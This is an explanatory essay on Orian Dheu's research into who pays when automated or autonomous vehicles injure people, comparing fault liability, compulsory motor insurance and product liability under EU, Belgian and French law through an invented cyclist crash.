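# Orian Dheu on liability for crashes of automated and autonomous vehicles in EU, Belgian and French law

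## Dheu's question: who pays when the driver does less of the driving?

When a vehicle that partly or wholly drives itself injures someone, the law has to settle who compensates the victim. It could be the person in the driver's seat, the vehicle's owner, an insurer or the manufacturer. The victim's claim usually falls under extra-contractual liability, the duty to compensate harm where the claim does not rest on a contract. For example, a cyclist has no contract with the motorist who knocks them over. Lawyers, including De Rey (2025) in *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law*, also call this field tort law or the law of delict.

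Much of this law is based on fault. Under fault liability, the victim must prove wrongful conduct, damage and a causal link between them. A clear example is a motorist who reads a text message, misses a red light and hits a cyclist. Strict liability does not require wrongful conduct by the person who must pay, but the victim must still prove damage and whatever else the particular rule requires, such as a product defect, and the defendant may have defences. *An EU Perspective on Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, by De Bruyne and Dheu, discusses a draft European Parliament report under which whoever deploys a high-risk AI system would be strictly liable. The deployer could avoid liability only by proving force majeure, roughly an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside event.

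Victims do better under strict liability because they do not have to prove fault, as *Towards a New Regime of Civil Liability for AI Systems* points out. In practice, fault-based and strict liability are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Morgan observes in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that in England, where motor insurance is compulsory, the standard of driver "fault" can come close to strict liability. But a fault rule still requires someone to have done something wrong, and automation gives drivers fewer opportunities to do so.

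### The research project

Orian Dheu, a legal researcher, joined the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, in February 2019 to work on this problem. The post was part of Safer Autonomous Systems, an EU-funded network that trained fifteen doctoral researchers and had Bosch, Airbus and Jaguar Land Rover among its participants. Dheu took the legal project, while the other researchers worked on technical problems such as electromagnetic interference, simulated test worlds and self-steering ships. According to Safer Autonomous Systems' *Orian Dheu, ESR15 (KU Leuven)* (2019), Dheu had earned a bachelor's degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and a master's in air law at Aix-Marseille, and had spent almost three years at the French civil aviation administration.

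The network started from an engineering concern about machine learning. Established safety standards assumed that a human could step in and that a system would stay the same once in use. Machine learning upsets both assumptions, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds. Traffic law similarly assumes that a human can step in. In *Living the life of a legal researcher*, a Safer Autonomous Systems blog post, Dheu asked who is legally responsible and who compensates the victim. The answers can differ, since a driver may be responsible while an insurer pays. The insurer may then try to recover the money from a manufacturer, a claim that lawyers call recourse.

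Dheu's doctoral project ran until September 2023 under the law professors Peggy Valcke and Ilse Samoy. Early plans covered ships and aircraft as well as cars, but the thesis, *Autonomous vehicles crashing the law*, covers only road vehicles. It compares extra-contractual liability and insurance in Belgian, French, UK and EU law to judge whether the existing frameworks are suitable, and then considers changes. The subtitle calls the study "prospective", which was unavoidable at the time. Roda (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Law*, described a French statute of December 2019 as only a general framework, with road trials allowed only under strict authorisation and no commercial sales yet.

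researchportal.be's *Orian Dheu* lists eight publications between 2019 and 2023, most of them with co-authors. Those closest to road crashes are the thesis itself and *The Emperor's new clothes* (2020), an article on how the law should conceive of the "new vehicle". Two articles of 2023 deal with reform. *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law*, with Jan De Bruyne, looks at the choices that any new liability rule for AI involves, and a piece with De Bruyne and Charlotte Ducuing assesses two proposals by the European Commission. One of the two, the AI Liability Directive, never became law: the proposal's withdrawal came in early 2025, as Mondaq's *Who's liable when AI takes the wheel* reports. The work most directly on Belgian crashes is a book chapter by Dheu, De Bruyne and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in Belgium*, which starts from the fact that Belgium has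 no special regime for these vehicles, so that victims must use the ordinary law.

### Three questions from 2019

The clearest short statement of the problem is Dheu's poster from the project's first year, *Civil liability challenges for the mobility field*. It matches three features of the technology with three possible legal effects. Each effect ends in a question mark and is best read as a question to investigate.

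In the poster, Dheu begins by asking whether manufacturers become more exposed to liability as vehicles grow more independent and the human operator's role shrinks. There is an obvious argument that they do, since fewer crashes will be a careless driver's fault and victims will look for someone else to sue, most naturally the manufacturer. De Bruyne and Werbrouck, in *Merging self-driving cars with the Law*, expect product liability to become more important for this reason. Morgan describes the same problem in English law, where compensation rests on negligence plus compulsory insurance, because a machine is not a person and a crash it causes therefore has no negligent driver.

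However, the argument works only where the victim's claim depends on the driver's fault. In a country that lets an injured cyclist recover from a motor insurer without any inquiry into fault, the cyclist has little reason to pursue the manufacturer, whether a person or the system was driving. The manufacturer may still end up paying, but only if the insurer wins a recourse claim against it. The answer to Dheu's question could therefore vary by country, with manufacturers compensating victims directly in some and reimbursing insurers in others.

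Dheu also asked whether the range of parties who might be liable is growing. A conventional crash involves drivers, owners and insurers, and occasionally a garage or carmaker. An automated vehicle may also depend on a software developer, a digital map supplier, a telecoms network, a fleet operator and perhaps someone monitoring it from a control room. Dheu calls all of these together a mobility "ecosystem". Having more possible defendants does not clearly help the victim, since each can blame the others, and a company is liable only if some rule places a duty on it.

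The remaining question is whether connectivity makes it harder to prove what caused the damage. Suppose a car brakes half a second late. The camera may have been dirty, which is the owner's responsibility, an overnight update may have changed how the software processes camera images, or data the car needed may not have arrived. These causes can also combine to do harm that none would have done alone. A victim can know every company involved and still be unable to show which one's failure caused the injury. De Bruyne and Dheu report that the European Commission acknowledged in its White Paper on AI that victims may struggle to "trace the damage back to a person", which a fault-based claim can require.

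### Levels of automation

How much of the driving the human still does depends on the vehicle. The usual measure is a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering body.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or helps for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in unprompted |
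| 3 | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions | Must take over on request |
| 4 | Performs the whole task under set conditions and deals with its own failures there | Need not take over within those conditions |
| 5 | Performs the whole task wherever a human could drive | Need not drive at all |

Dheu's poster shows the scale as two opposite trends, with the machine's decisional autonomy rising as human control falls. That describes the technology fairly, but liability changes in steps, and the biggest is between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 vehicle still needs a human driver, who may stop watching the road but has to respond when the system signals them to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, a court can examine that failure for fault. At level 4, as long as the vehicle stays within its set conditions, such as certain roads or weather, nobody has to take over, and there may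 be nobody on board who could.

People use the word "autonomous" differently. Dheu noted on the poster that autonomous systems have no universally accepted definition, and broadly defined them as systems that can take decisions autonomously and adapt to their environment. A level 3 car might well meet that definition. In the narrower sense, an autonomous vehicle is a level 4 or 5 vehicle, which drives itself without relying on a human to take over, at least within set conditions. An "automated vehicle" performs the driving task some of the time and may need a human.

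An SAE level is an engineering classification and has no legal force of its own. It describes a driving feature more than a whole car, and the same car may offer level 3 on a motorway and level 2 in town. So after a crash, someone has to establish which feature was active in the seconds before the impact and whether the vehicle was within that feature's set conditions.

Level 3 also raises a human problem. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021), which Dheu co-wrote, sets out a research agenda that grew from a workshop of about 25 people. It distinguishes overtrust, where a person credits a system with more ability than it has, from complacency, where a person stops paying attention although attention is still due. In one experiment it reviews, people in a staged emergency tended to ignore the emergency signs and follow a robot that had already malfunctioned. That situation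 is quite different from sitting in a car in traffic, so the experiment gives only indirect support for expecting drivers to miss a request to take over. The definition of complacency is more useful to a lawyer, because it raises the awkward question of how much attention is still due from someone whom a level 3 system has allowed to relax.

### What the EU decides and what each country decides

The EU has harmonised compulsory insurance, through the Motor Insurance Directive, and producers' liability for defective products, through the Product Liability Directive. It has not harmonised the rules on who else is liable for a road crash, so national law mostly decides whether the driver, the owner or the custodian must pay. The custodian (*gardien* in French) is the person with power of direction and control over a thing. Polad, in *Liability Perspective for Users of Autonomous Vehicles in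 the EU*, points out that the EU has no common rules on the liability of people who use autonomous vehicles, which makes the differences between member states more prominent.

The two layers depend on each other. A duty to insure against liability relies on another rule, usually a national one, to determine who is liable and for what. So if the same model of car, running the same software, hit a cyclist in Kortrijk, Belgium, or in nearby Lille, France, a claim against the manufacturer would rest on much the same European rules in both places, but the rules for a claim against the driver or owner might differ.

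National laws differ in their basic approach as well as in detail. In *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas compare Germany's special rules, which concentrate on the vehicle's keeper and driver, with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which applies in England and concentrates on insurance. Both legislatures wrote these rules with automated vehicles in mind. According to Dheu and colleagues, Belgium had no such regime, which makes it a good example for studying what older law can do.

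### An invented crash

This illustrative example is not from Dheu's work. A vehicle hits a cyclist who is crossing a junction on a green light and has done nothing wrong. The cyclist breaks a leg and misses two months of work, and the bicycle is destroyed. Three versions of this crash differ in who or what was driving and what the human was supposed to do.

In variant A, the vehicle is a private car with a level 3 system switched on and its owner in the driver's seat. Roadworks have hidden the lane markings. The system detects that it is reaching its limits and signals the driver to take over, first with a light and then with a loud tone. The driver hears the tone but does nothing because he or she wants to see the end of a film. The car is still slowing down when it hits the cyclist.

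Variant B has the same car, the same owner in the same seat and the same film. This time the markings are clear and the system is within its set conditions, but it mistakes the cyclist for part of the roadside. It doesn't ask the driver to take over, and the driver looks up at the sound of the impact.

In variant C the vehicle is a level 4 shuttle that a transport company owns and runs on a fixed route. It carries passengers but has no driver, steering wheel or pedals. It does not brake for the cyclist, and nobody at the roadside can tell why.

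## Driver fault and compulsory insurance in Belgium and France

Dheu and colleagues noted in 2024 that victims must rely on ordinary Belgian law. Part of that law changed on 1 January 2025, when Book 6 of the Belgian Civil Code, which restates the general rules on extra-contractual liability, took effect.

In the hypothetical crash, Belgian law requires a motor insurer to pay for the cyclist's injury and lost earnings even if nobody drove badly, but a claim for the ruined bicycle normally requires someone's fault or a defect in the vehicle. French law covers all these losses under one no-fault scheme. The conduct of the person behind the wheel therefore matters less to the victim than one might expect, though in Belgium it can still determine who pays for the bicycle.

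### Driver fault under Book 6

Under Article 6.5, people are liable for damage that they cause through their fault. Under Article 6.6, a driver is at fault if they break a legal rule that requires or forbids specific conduct, such as the rule against passing a red light, or if they breach the general duty of care by not acting as a prudent and reasonable person would in the same circumstances. According to *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile* (George, 2025), courts may consider how foreseeable the harm was, how much effort it would have taken to avoid and the state of scientific knowledge, among other things.

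A driver can still breach the duty of care in an automated car, for example by switching the system on in conditions it cannot handle, such as heavy snow, or by failing to brake after noticing that the car is heading for a cyclist. A driver might also grab the wheel unnecessarily and steer into someone the system would have avoided. George adds people who choose a fully autonomous system despite warnings about its dangers. Taken literally, that could make it a fault simply to use a level 4 car, which would be hard to justify if the authorities had approved the car for that use.

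A driver who fails to intervene is at fault only if they should have been watching. Drivers must always watch at level 2, but not at level 3 until the system asks for help, or at level 4 while the vehicle is within its set conditions. In a University of Liège master's thesis, *L'impact de l'essor de la voiture autonome sur le secteur des assurances*, Thomas concludes that it becomes difficult to blame someone who has no active part in the driving.

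The fault must also have caused the damage. Belgian courts ask whether the damage would have happened in the same way without the fault. If a level 3 driver ignores a request to take over, but the request came so late that even an alert driver would have hit the cyclist, the driver's carelessness did not cause the damage. If the evidence leaves real doubt about causation, Article 6.22 allows partial compensation in proportion to the likelihood that the fault caused the damage. A court that put the likelihood at 60% could award 60% of the value of the bicycle.

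Breaking a specific traffic rule counts as a fault even if the driver was otherwise careful. So when a car runs a red light by itself, the person in the driver's seat may appear to have committed a fault without doing anything. Article 6.7, on force majeure, may excuse that person. It applies when someone could not possibly have complied with the rule, unless their own fault created the impossibility. Courts consider whether the event was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but they no longer have to find that it was both.

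A driver could defend himself by comparing the car's sudden manoeuvre to a heart attack at the wheel. Carmakers program their systems to obey the Highway Code, Belgium's traffic rules, so a driver has little reason to expect the car to break them. However, anyone who switches on such a system knows that it will sometimes make mistakes, and the law does not require a person to foresee the exact accident. The comparison still seems to favour the driver, because everybody also knows that people have heart attacks. But a driver who ignored a recall notice for the braking software would have a weak defence, as would one who ignored chest pains all morning. In 2025 George knew of no published Belgian decision or pending case on liability for AI, so courts have yet to choose between these arguments.

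### What the Motor Insurance Directive requires

Even a driver who is clearly at fault may be unable to pay for a serious injury. The European Union's Motor Insurance Directive (*Directive 2009/103/EC*, 2009) therefore requires member states to ensure that insurance covers civil liability for the use of vehicles based in their territory. The minimum cover is €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim for personal injury, and €1.3 million per accident for property damage. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot make them pay an excess. The insurer has three months to make a reasoned offer or, if it disputes liability or the amount remains unclear, to give a reasoned reply.

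The duty to insure does not depend on having a human driver. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021), which amended the older directive, defines the use of a vehicle as any use consistent with its function as a means of transport at the time of the accident, whether it is moving or stationary. In *Línea Directa* (2019), a Spanish case, the EU Court of Justice had already held that a car was in use when its electrical circuit started a fire, although it had been parked in a private garage for more than a day. By the same reasoning, a driverless shuttle carrying passengers is surely in use. The 2021 amendment requires the European Commission to keep the directive under review as autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles spread, but contains no special rule for them.

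The directive leaves liability mostly to national law, so insurance must cover the injuries of pedestrians and cyclists only where national civil law entitles them to compensation. If national law made nobody liable for the crash of a vehicle without a driver, the insurer would have nothing to cover.

The Court of Justice limits that freedom. In *Ruiz Bernáldez* (1996), which concerned a drunk driver in Spain, it held that an insurer could not rely on a statute or a policy term to refuse to compensate the victim, although it could recover the money from its customer afterwards. *Candolin* (2005) concerned passengers in Finland who had got into a car with a drunk driver. The Court ruled that national law may not use a general rule about a passenger's contribution to the harm to refuse or disproportionately limit that passenger's compensation. Only exceptional circumstances, assessed case by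 case, can justify a reduction.

The Court left more to national law in *Ambrósio Lavrador* (2011), where a child cyclist died in a collision with a car. Portuguese law excluded the motorist's no-fault liability when the victim alone was responsible for the accident. The Court accepted this because the rule determined whether the motorist was liable and did not reduce the insurance cover for an existing liability.

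These cases suggest that an insurer that accepts the liability of an automated vehicle's owner could not refuse to pay the cyclist because software was driving. A country whose law made nobody liable for such a crash would probably not breach the directive for that reason alone. Skipped maintenance should not defeat the victim's claim. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, clauses that exclude people who breach technical rules on the vehicle's condition and safety have no effect against injured third parties. This could matter if an owner had failed to install a required update.

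### Article 29bis in Belgium

Belgium goes well beyond this minimum for personal injury. Article 29bis of the Act of 21 November 1989 requires the insurers of the vehicles involved in a traffic accident to compensate victims other than drivers for injury or death. The victim does not have to prove fault. If several vehicles are involved, the victim can claim the full amount from any of their insurers.

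The Act does not define "involved". Belgian courts read the word broadly and count a vehicle as involved if it played some part in the accident, even without causing it. The cyclist therefore does not need to know whether the camera, the software or the driver failed. The insurer could not rely on force majeure either, since the Act keeps it liable when the accident results from pure chance. It has to pay even if the driver caused the harm on purpose.

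The scheme covers passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. It excludes victims over 14 who wanted both the accident and its consequences, but a victim's ordinary carelessness does not affect their claim. Electric bicycle riders can also qualify. In *Case C-286/22, KBC Verzekeringen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a bicycle whose motor only assisted the rider was not a "vehicle" under the directive, even if it had a boost function that worked once the rider had started pedalling. Belgian law uses an equivalent concept, so the rider of such a bicycle does not count as the driver of a motor vehicle.

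Article 29bis does not cover most property. It makes an exception for clothing, and it treats damage to devices that compensate for a disability as bodily injury. Claims for other property, such as a bicycle, remain subject to the ordinary rules on liability.

Drivers cannot use the scheme for their own injuries. The Belgian legislature wanted to protect people exposed to motor traffic and regarded motorists as the source of the danger. An injured driver must therefore prove that someone else is liable or rely on separate personal insurance.

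### The loi Badinter in France

France has had a similar scheme since the Act of 5 July 1985, known as the loi Badinter after Robert Badinter, then justice minister. It applies to victims of traffic accidents involving a motor vehicle. French courts treat a vehicle as involved if it played any role in the accident. Physical contact is enough, even with a parked car, but without contact the victim has to show what role the vehicle played.

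The 1985 Act makes the vehicle's driver or custodian liable, and the motor insurer normally pays. Neither the driver nor the custodian can rely on force majeure or the act of a third party, so a software malfunction or a hacker's false signal would be no defence. A pedestrian, cyclist or passenger loses compensation for an injury only if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Courts find such fault only in deliberate and exceptionally serious behaviour, such as running across a motorway for no good reason. Even then, victims under 16, over 70 or with a severe disability keep their claim unless they deliberately sought the harm.

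Unlike Article 29bis, the French scheme also covers property damage. The victim's own fault can reduce or exclude compensation for that damage, but the cyclist in the example was not at fault and would recover the value of the bicycle.

France also treats drivers less harshly than Belgium does. An injured driver can claim from the driver or custodian of another vehicle involved, though the injured driver's own fault may reduce or exclude the award. A driver who is not the custodian of the car they were driving can also claim from its custodian. The usual justification for treating drivers worse than passengers is much less convincing when the injured person in the driver's seat had no control over what the car did, because it is that drivers control the dangerous machine and should answer for how they use it.

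### Driver or passenger at level 4?

In both countries, much depends on who counts as a driver. George describes the line between driver and passenger as very thin in an autonomous vehicle and recommends revising the concept of driver. Suppose a level 4 car is taking its owner home when it handles a bend badly and hits a wall. Article 29bis obliges the car's insurer to pay for the owner's injuries if the owner was a passenger, but not if the owner was the driver.

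The owner started the car, chose the destination and may have a steering wheel within reach, which suggests a driver, but the owner had no duty to watch the road or take over. In a 2000 decision about a driving lesson, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, treated the instructor as the driver, although the pupil held the wheel, because the instructor had authority over the driving and a second set of controls. A driver therefore need not be the person who is steering. But the instructor also had to correct the pupil's mistakes, whereas the owner of a level 4 car may be able to step in without having any duty to do so. "Passenger" thus seems the better description while the car stays within its set conditions, and the case for it is stronger if the car has no controls for its occupants.

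In France, an owner who was travelling alone might not be able to claim compensation, even as a passenger. The 1985 Act gives passengers a claim against the driver or the custodian. In this accident there was no driver, and the custodian was probably the owner, who cannot sue themselves. The Belgian article avoids this problem because it places the duty to pay directly on the insurer.

### The French custodian when nobody drives

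If the vehicle has no driver, a victim outside it can claim against its custodian instead. French courts presume that the owner has the power of direction and control required of a custodian. The owner can rebut this presumption by showing that someone else, such as a renter, had taken over that power.

A self-driving vehicle can have a custodian even if nobody in it directs or controls it, because custody has never required constant control. A parked car has a custodian, and so does one that rolls down a hill after its owner has walked away. A company that decides when and where its shuttle runs, and can withdraw it from service, has at least as much power over it as the owner of a parked car has over the car.

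The manufacturer may also count as the vehicle's custodian, since it designs the driving software, updates it remotely and decides where the system may operate. French courts have sometimes divided custody. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the Cour de cassation accepted that a manufacturer could remain responsible for a thing's internal structure while someone else handled it. Extending that idea to traffic accidents would complicate claims that the 1985 Act was meant to simplify. The choice of custodian may also matter little to the victim, because the same insurer would usually pay in either case. French motor policies must cover the liability of anyone who has custody of the vehicle or drives it, even without permission, though garages, dealers and vehicle inspectors need their own cover.

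### The French rules of 2021

In April 2021 the French government issued an ordinance on vehicles with delegated driving, followed in June by a decree with the detailed rules. The ordinance covers criminal responsibility and the conditions for using these vehicles, but does not change compensation under the 1985 Act.

French drivers are normally responsible for the traffic offences they commit. Under the ordinance, they are not responsible for offences that result from the vehicle's manoeuvres while an automated system is driving within its conditions of use. They must remain fit and ready to respond to a request to take over. They become responsible again when they take control, or if they have not done so by the end of the transition period that follows a request. They also become responsible if they ignore police instructions or fail to give way to emergency vehicles.

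While the system is driving as intended, the manufacturer can be criminally liable for involuntary injury or death, but only if a court finds the manufacturer at fault. A prosecution could therefore fail even if the cyclist receives full compensation. A driver whom the ordinance protects from prosecution may still be liable to the cyclist under the 1985 Act, with the insurer paying.

The ordinance still calls the person in a level 3 car a driver. This supports treating that person as a driver in a civil claim too, although the ordinance does not define the term for the 1985 Act. A companion ordinance of the same day gives insurers access to data showing whether the system was driving before an accident, which they may need to settle claims or seek recourse against a manufacturer.

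### Applying the rules to the invented crash

The table shows who would pay the cyclist if each variant happened in Belgium or in France.

| Variant | Belgium: leg and lost earnings | Belgium: bicycle | France: all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: level 3, driver ignores the request | Motor insurer | Motor insurer, because the driver was at fault | Motor insurer |
| B: level 3, no request | Motor insurer | Uncertain, as the driver may not be at fault | Motor insurer |
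| C: level 4 shuttle, no driver | Motor insurer | Nobody, unless the cyclist proves another party's fault or a defect | Motor insurer, with the company as custodian |

In variant A the driver heard the tone and kept watching the film, which a prudent person would not have done. The Belgian insurer could dispute only whether a prompt response would have prevented the collision. If the crash happened in France, prosecutors would need the exact timing, because the driver becomes responsible again for the car's manoeuvres when the transition period ends, and the car was still slowing down when it hit the cyclist.

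Variant B is harder under Belgian law, because the driver did not ignore any request. But if the Highway Code in force that day still required a level 3 driver to keep the vehicle under control, watching a film could be a fault. If the code allowed the driver to look away, the remaining argument for fault would be that the car failed to give way to the cyclist, and force majeure could then excuse the driver. In France the same driver would not be criminally liable for the car's manoeuvre, and prosecutors would have to look for a fault by the manufacturer.

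Variant C depends first on whether the shuttle may legally operate. Altius' *Autonomous vehicles*, an undated note from a Belgian law firm, reports that Belgium would have to change its traffic rules to allow fully driverless vehicles, although the minister can temporarily exempt test vehicles. France already has a framework for automated passenger services on predefined routes or in predefined areas, including rules on remote intervention.

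The lack of a driver does not prevent the cyclist from being compensated for the broken leg in Belgium. Article 29bis refers to insurers that cover the liability of a vehicle's owner, driver or holder, and the transport company is the owner. The article also applies if the company is one of the public bodies that the law exempts from buying insurance. To claim for damage to the bicycle, the cyclist could argue that the company itself was at fault, perhaps because it maintained the shuttle badly or ignored earlier incidents. Without such evidence, this claim would have to rest on a defect in the shuttle.

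## Defective vehicles: the liability of custodians and manufacturers

Article 29bis does not cover the ruined bicycle, but the Belgian cyclist in variant C could claim for it against the driverless shuttle's custodian or manufacturer by proving that the shuttle was defective. Belgian law makes the custodian of a defective thing strictly liable, and the Product Liability Directive does the same for the manufacturer. A defect may also allow the motor insurer to recover what it paid for the cyclist's injured leg.

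### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The EU adopted this test in its 1985 Product Liability Directive and kept it in the 2024 replacement. The injured person's own expectations don't matter, and neither does the care the manufacturer took. Courts look at all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it.

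A brake cable that snaps on a new car is plainly defective. Driving software is harder to judge, because even a car with very good software will sometimes crash, and nobody is entitled to expect otherwise. A court has to decide how well the software should have driven, but neither directive specifies what to compare it with.

The most natural comparison is with a careful human driver, the standard courts already use to judge fault. In variant B, where the system misclassified the cyclist as part of the roadside, a careful driver would probably have braked, so the car would be defective. UN Regulation No 157, which sets approval requirements for level 3 lane-keeping systems, also uses a competent and careful human driver to determine which collisions a system should prevent, although it covers only roads closed to cyclists. But software and people fail differently. A system that never tires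 may prevent many ordinary crashes but occasionally make a mistake that no person would make. A court that looked only at that mistake would find a comparatively safe car defective. The comparison can also be too lenient, because a car with radar can detect obstacles in fog that no human could see.

A comparison with the average human driver is based on the software's whole record. Suppose human drivers injure ten cyclists per 100 million kilometres on a certain kind of road and the software injures four. By that measure the car is not defective, even if it drove into a cyclist in plain view. But the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whose driving the law does not accept as good enough. The cyclist would also be worse off than if a person had made the same mistake, because a court would find that person at fault.

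A court could instead ask what other systems of the same age would have done. If three competing systems would have recognised the cyclist from the same camera images, the cyclist has strong evidence of a defect. But the best system cannot set the standard alone, because under the 2024 directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The test also doesn't work for the first system of its kind, which has no competitors.

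The careful human driver probably works best as a minimum standard. If the law allows a level 3 driver to look away, other road users lose the protection of that driver's attention and can fairly expect the system to replace it. The performance of other systems then matters most where machines can do better than people.

A finding that one car is defective may also apply to others of the same model. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU Court of Justice held that if a model has a potential defect, a court may treat every device of that model as defective without proof that the individual device is faulty. The Court stressed the patients' vulnerability, so its reasoning may not carry over fully to cars. Still, cars running the same software version have identical software errors, which makes their defects more alike than those of pacemakers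 with a seal that degrades over time.

### The Belgian custodian of a defective vehicle

Article 6.16 of the Belgian Civil Code makes the custodian of a tangible thing liable for damage caused by a defect in it, even if the custodian was not at fault and did not know of the defect. Belgian law, like French law, presumes that the owner is the custodian unless the owner proves that someone else had the necessary power over the thing without being subordinate to another person. An employee who supervises the shuttle from a control room is not the shuttle's custodian, because the employee follows the company's instructions.

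Before 2025, Belgian courts looked for an abnormal characteristic by comparing the thing with a normal model of its type. That worked for a car with a cracked axle, but less well for a fleet whose cars all had the same software flaw, because each car was normal for its type. Article 6.16 now uses the same safety test as product liability because the legislature wanted courts to interpret "defect" uniformly.

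Software is not tangible, and Meunier (2026), in *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a University of Liège master's thesis, concludes that Article 6.16 excludes AI that consists purely of software. A vehicle, however, is tangible, and its driving software is arguably one of its characteristics. On that view, a shuttle that cannot recognise cyclists is unsafe whether the cause is its camera lens or its software. The answer is less clear when the failing software runs elsewhere, for example on a map supplier's server. The owner could argue that only the map was defective. The cyclist could reply that a shuttle is itself unsafe if it follows a wrong map without checking it against its own cameras.

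Meunier also thinks it is impossible to identify the custodian of a self-learning system. For vehicles, the presumption mostly avoids that problem, because the transport company remains the custodian unless it proves that someone else had custody. The company probably could not prove this just by showing that the manufacturer can update the software, as long as the company controls the shuttle's daily use.

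A cyclist who proves a defect in variant C can therefore claim the value of the bicycle from the company, and the company's motor insurer would normally pay. EU law allows this. In *Dutrueux* (2011), the Court of Justice allowed France to hold a hospital liable without fault after its defective heated mattress burned a patient, because the hospital had only used the mattress and was not part of the chain that made and sold it. A Belgian claim that treated the manufacturer as custodian would be more doubtful, since member states may not add a second strict liability for manufacturers based on the same defect.

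### The 1985 and 2024 directives compared

A claim against the manufacturer rests on national rules that implement the EU's 1985 directive. In Belgium, these are in Book 6 of the Civil Code. The law firm CMS notes that Article 6.43 makes the producer strictly liable. In France, the rules are in Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for newer products.

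| Point | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Not mentioned | A product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
| Learning after sale | Not mentioned | Relevant to whether the product is defective |
| Defect that arises after sale | The manufacturer has a defence | No defence if the cause is software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control |
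| Defect that nobody could have discovered | A defence, judged when the product went into circulation | Still a defence, but knowledge gained during the manufacturer's later control can count |
| Evidence held by the manufacturer | Left to national procedure | The manufacturer must disclose it if the claim is plausible |
| Burden of proof | The claimant proves damage, defect and causation | The same, with rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation |
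| Property damage | €500 threshold; property mainly for private use | No threshold; excludes property used only for work |

Although the 1985 directive does not mention software, faulty software can make a car defective, because the car is a movable object and therefore a product. It is unclear whether the directive covers companies that supply only software or data. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper defective, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. A map supplier could have made a similar argument.

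Under the 2024 directive, a supplier of defective software is liable alongside the carmaker if its component made the car defective. The provider of a digital service that the car needs to perform one of its functions, such as a traffic data feed, is liable on the same basis, though the preamble excludes internet access providers. This partly answers Dheu's question about whether the range of liable parties is growing. It also deals with the worry that each company will blame the others, because a claimant can recover the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

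The change on updates is probably the most important one for vehicles. A car might brake correctly for cyclists when it leaves the factory, then start confusing them with road signs after an update two years later. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer can argue that the defect did not exist when the car went into circulation. Under the 2024 directive, it cannot rely on that argument if it supplied or authorised the update. In *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*, a report for the Paris Bar, Kowalski (2026) gives a faulty remote update to an autonomous vehicle as an example of this extended liability.

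A manufacturer keeps control in this sense merely by being able to send updates, so it can be liable for failing to send one that was needed for safety. According to the preamble, this liability does not cover an owner's failure to install an update that the manufacturer supplied.

The development-risk defence remains available in principle, though member states can exclude it within limits. It covers only defects that no one could have discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own failure to test. The new wording refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was under the manufacturer's control. The more convincing reading is that a manufacturer cannot ignore what it learns from its fleet after sale, because otherwise the reference to control would add little.

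Under the 2024 directive, courts presume a defect in three situations: the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product does not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or the causal link, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

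The directive's presumptions do not help a cyclist who sues the shuttle company as custodian, because a claim under Article 6.16 follows the ordinary Belgian rules of evidence. Under those rules, courts can infer a defect from a thing's behaviour only after excluding other explanations. A court might therefore find the shuttle defective in a claim against the manufacturer but find the defect unproven in a claim against the company, even though the definition of defect is the same.

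In *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI*, De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing (2023) evaluated the Commission's draft of this directive together with the proposed AI Liability Directive. They described both as attempts to adapt tort rules to the digital age, the circular economy and global value chains. The AI Liability Directive was formally withdrawn on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

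The product liability draft they evaluated was less favourable to victims of vehicle crashes than the final text in at least two ways. The draft tied the manufacturer's control to updates and changes that the manufacturer authorised, and Parliament and the Council added the mere ability to supply updates. In technically complex cases, the draft also required claimants to show both that a defect was likely and that the product had contributed to the damage. The final text drops the separate requirement to show contribution.

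### Which directive applies to which vehicle

The directive that applies depends on when the individual vehicle first reached the EU market, regardless of when the crash happened or the model was launched. The 2024 directive covers vehicles placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. The 2024 directive's original wording left out products that reached the market on 9 December itself, but a correction in May 2026 included them. Two identical cars built in the same week could fall under different directives if a dealer received one before 9 December and the other on or after that date.

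An older car may receive new software after the changeover. According to the preamble, if an update substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly available from then on. An update that turned a level 2 car into a level 3 car might well be a substantial modification, if the manufacturer had not foreseen the change in its original risk assessment and the change increased the danger. A routine correction would not be one, though a victim could still argue that it was itself a new software product. Courts have yet to decide whether the 2024 directive would then apply to a claim about an older car.

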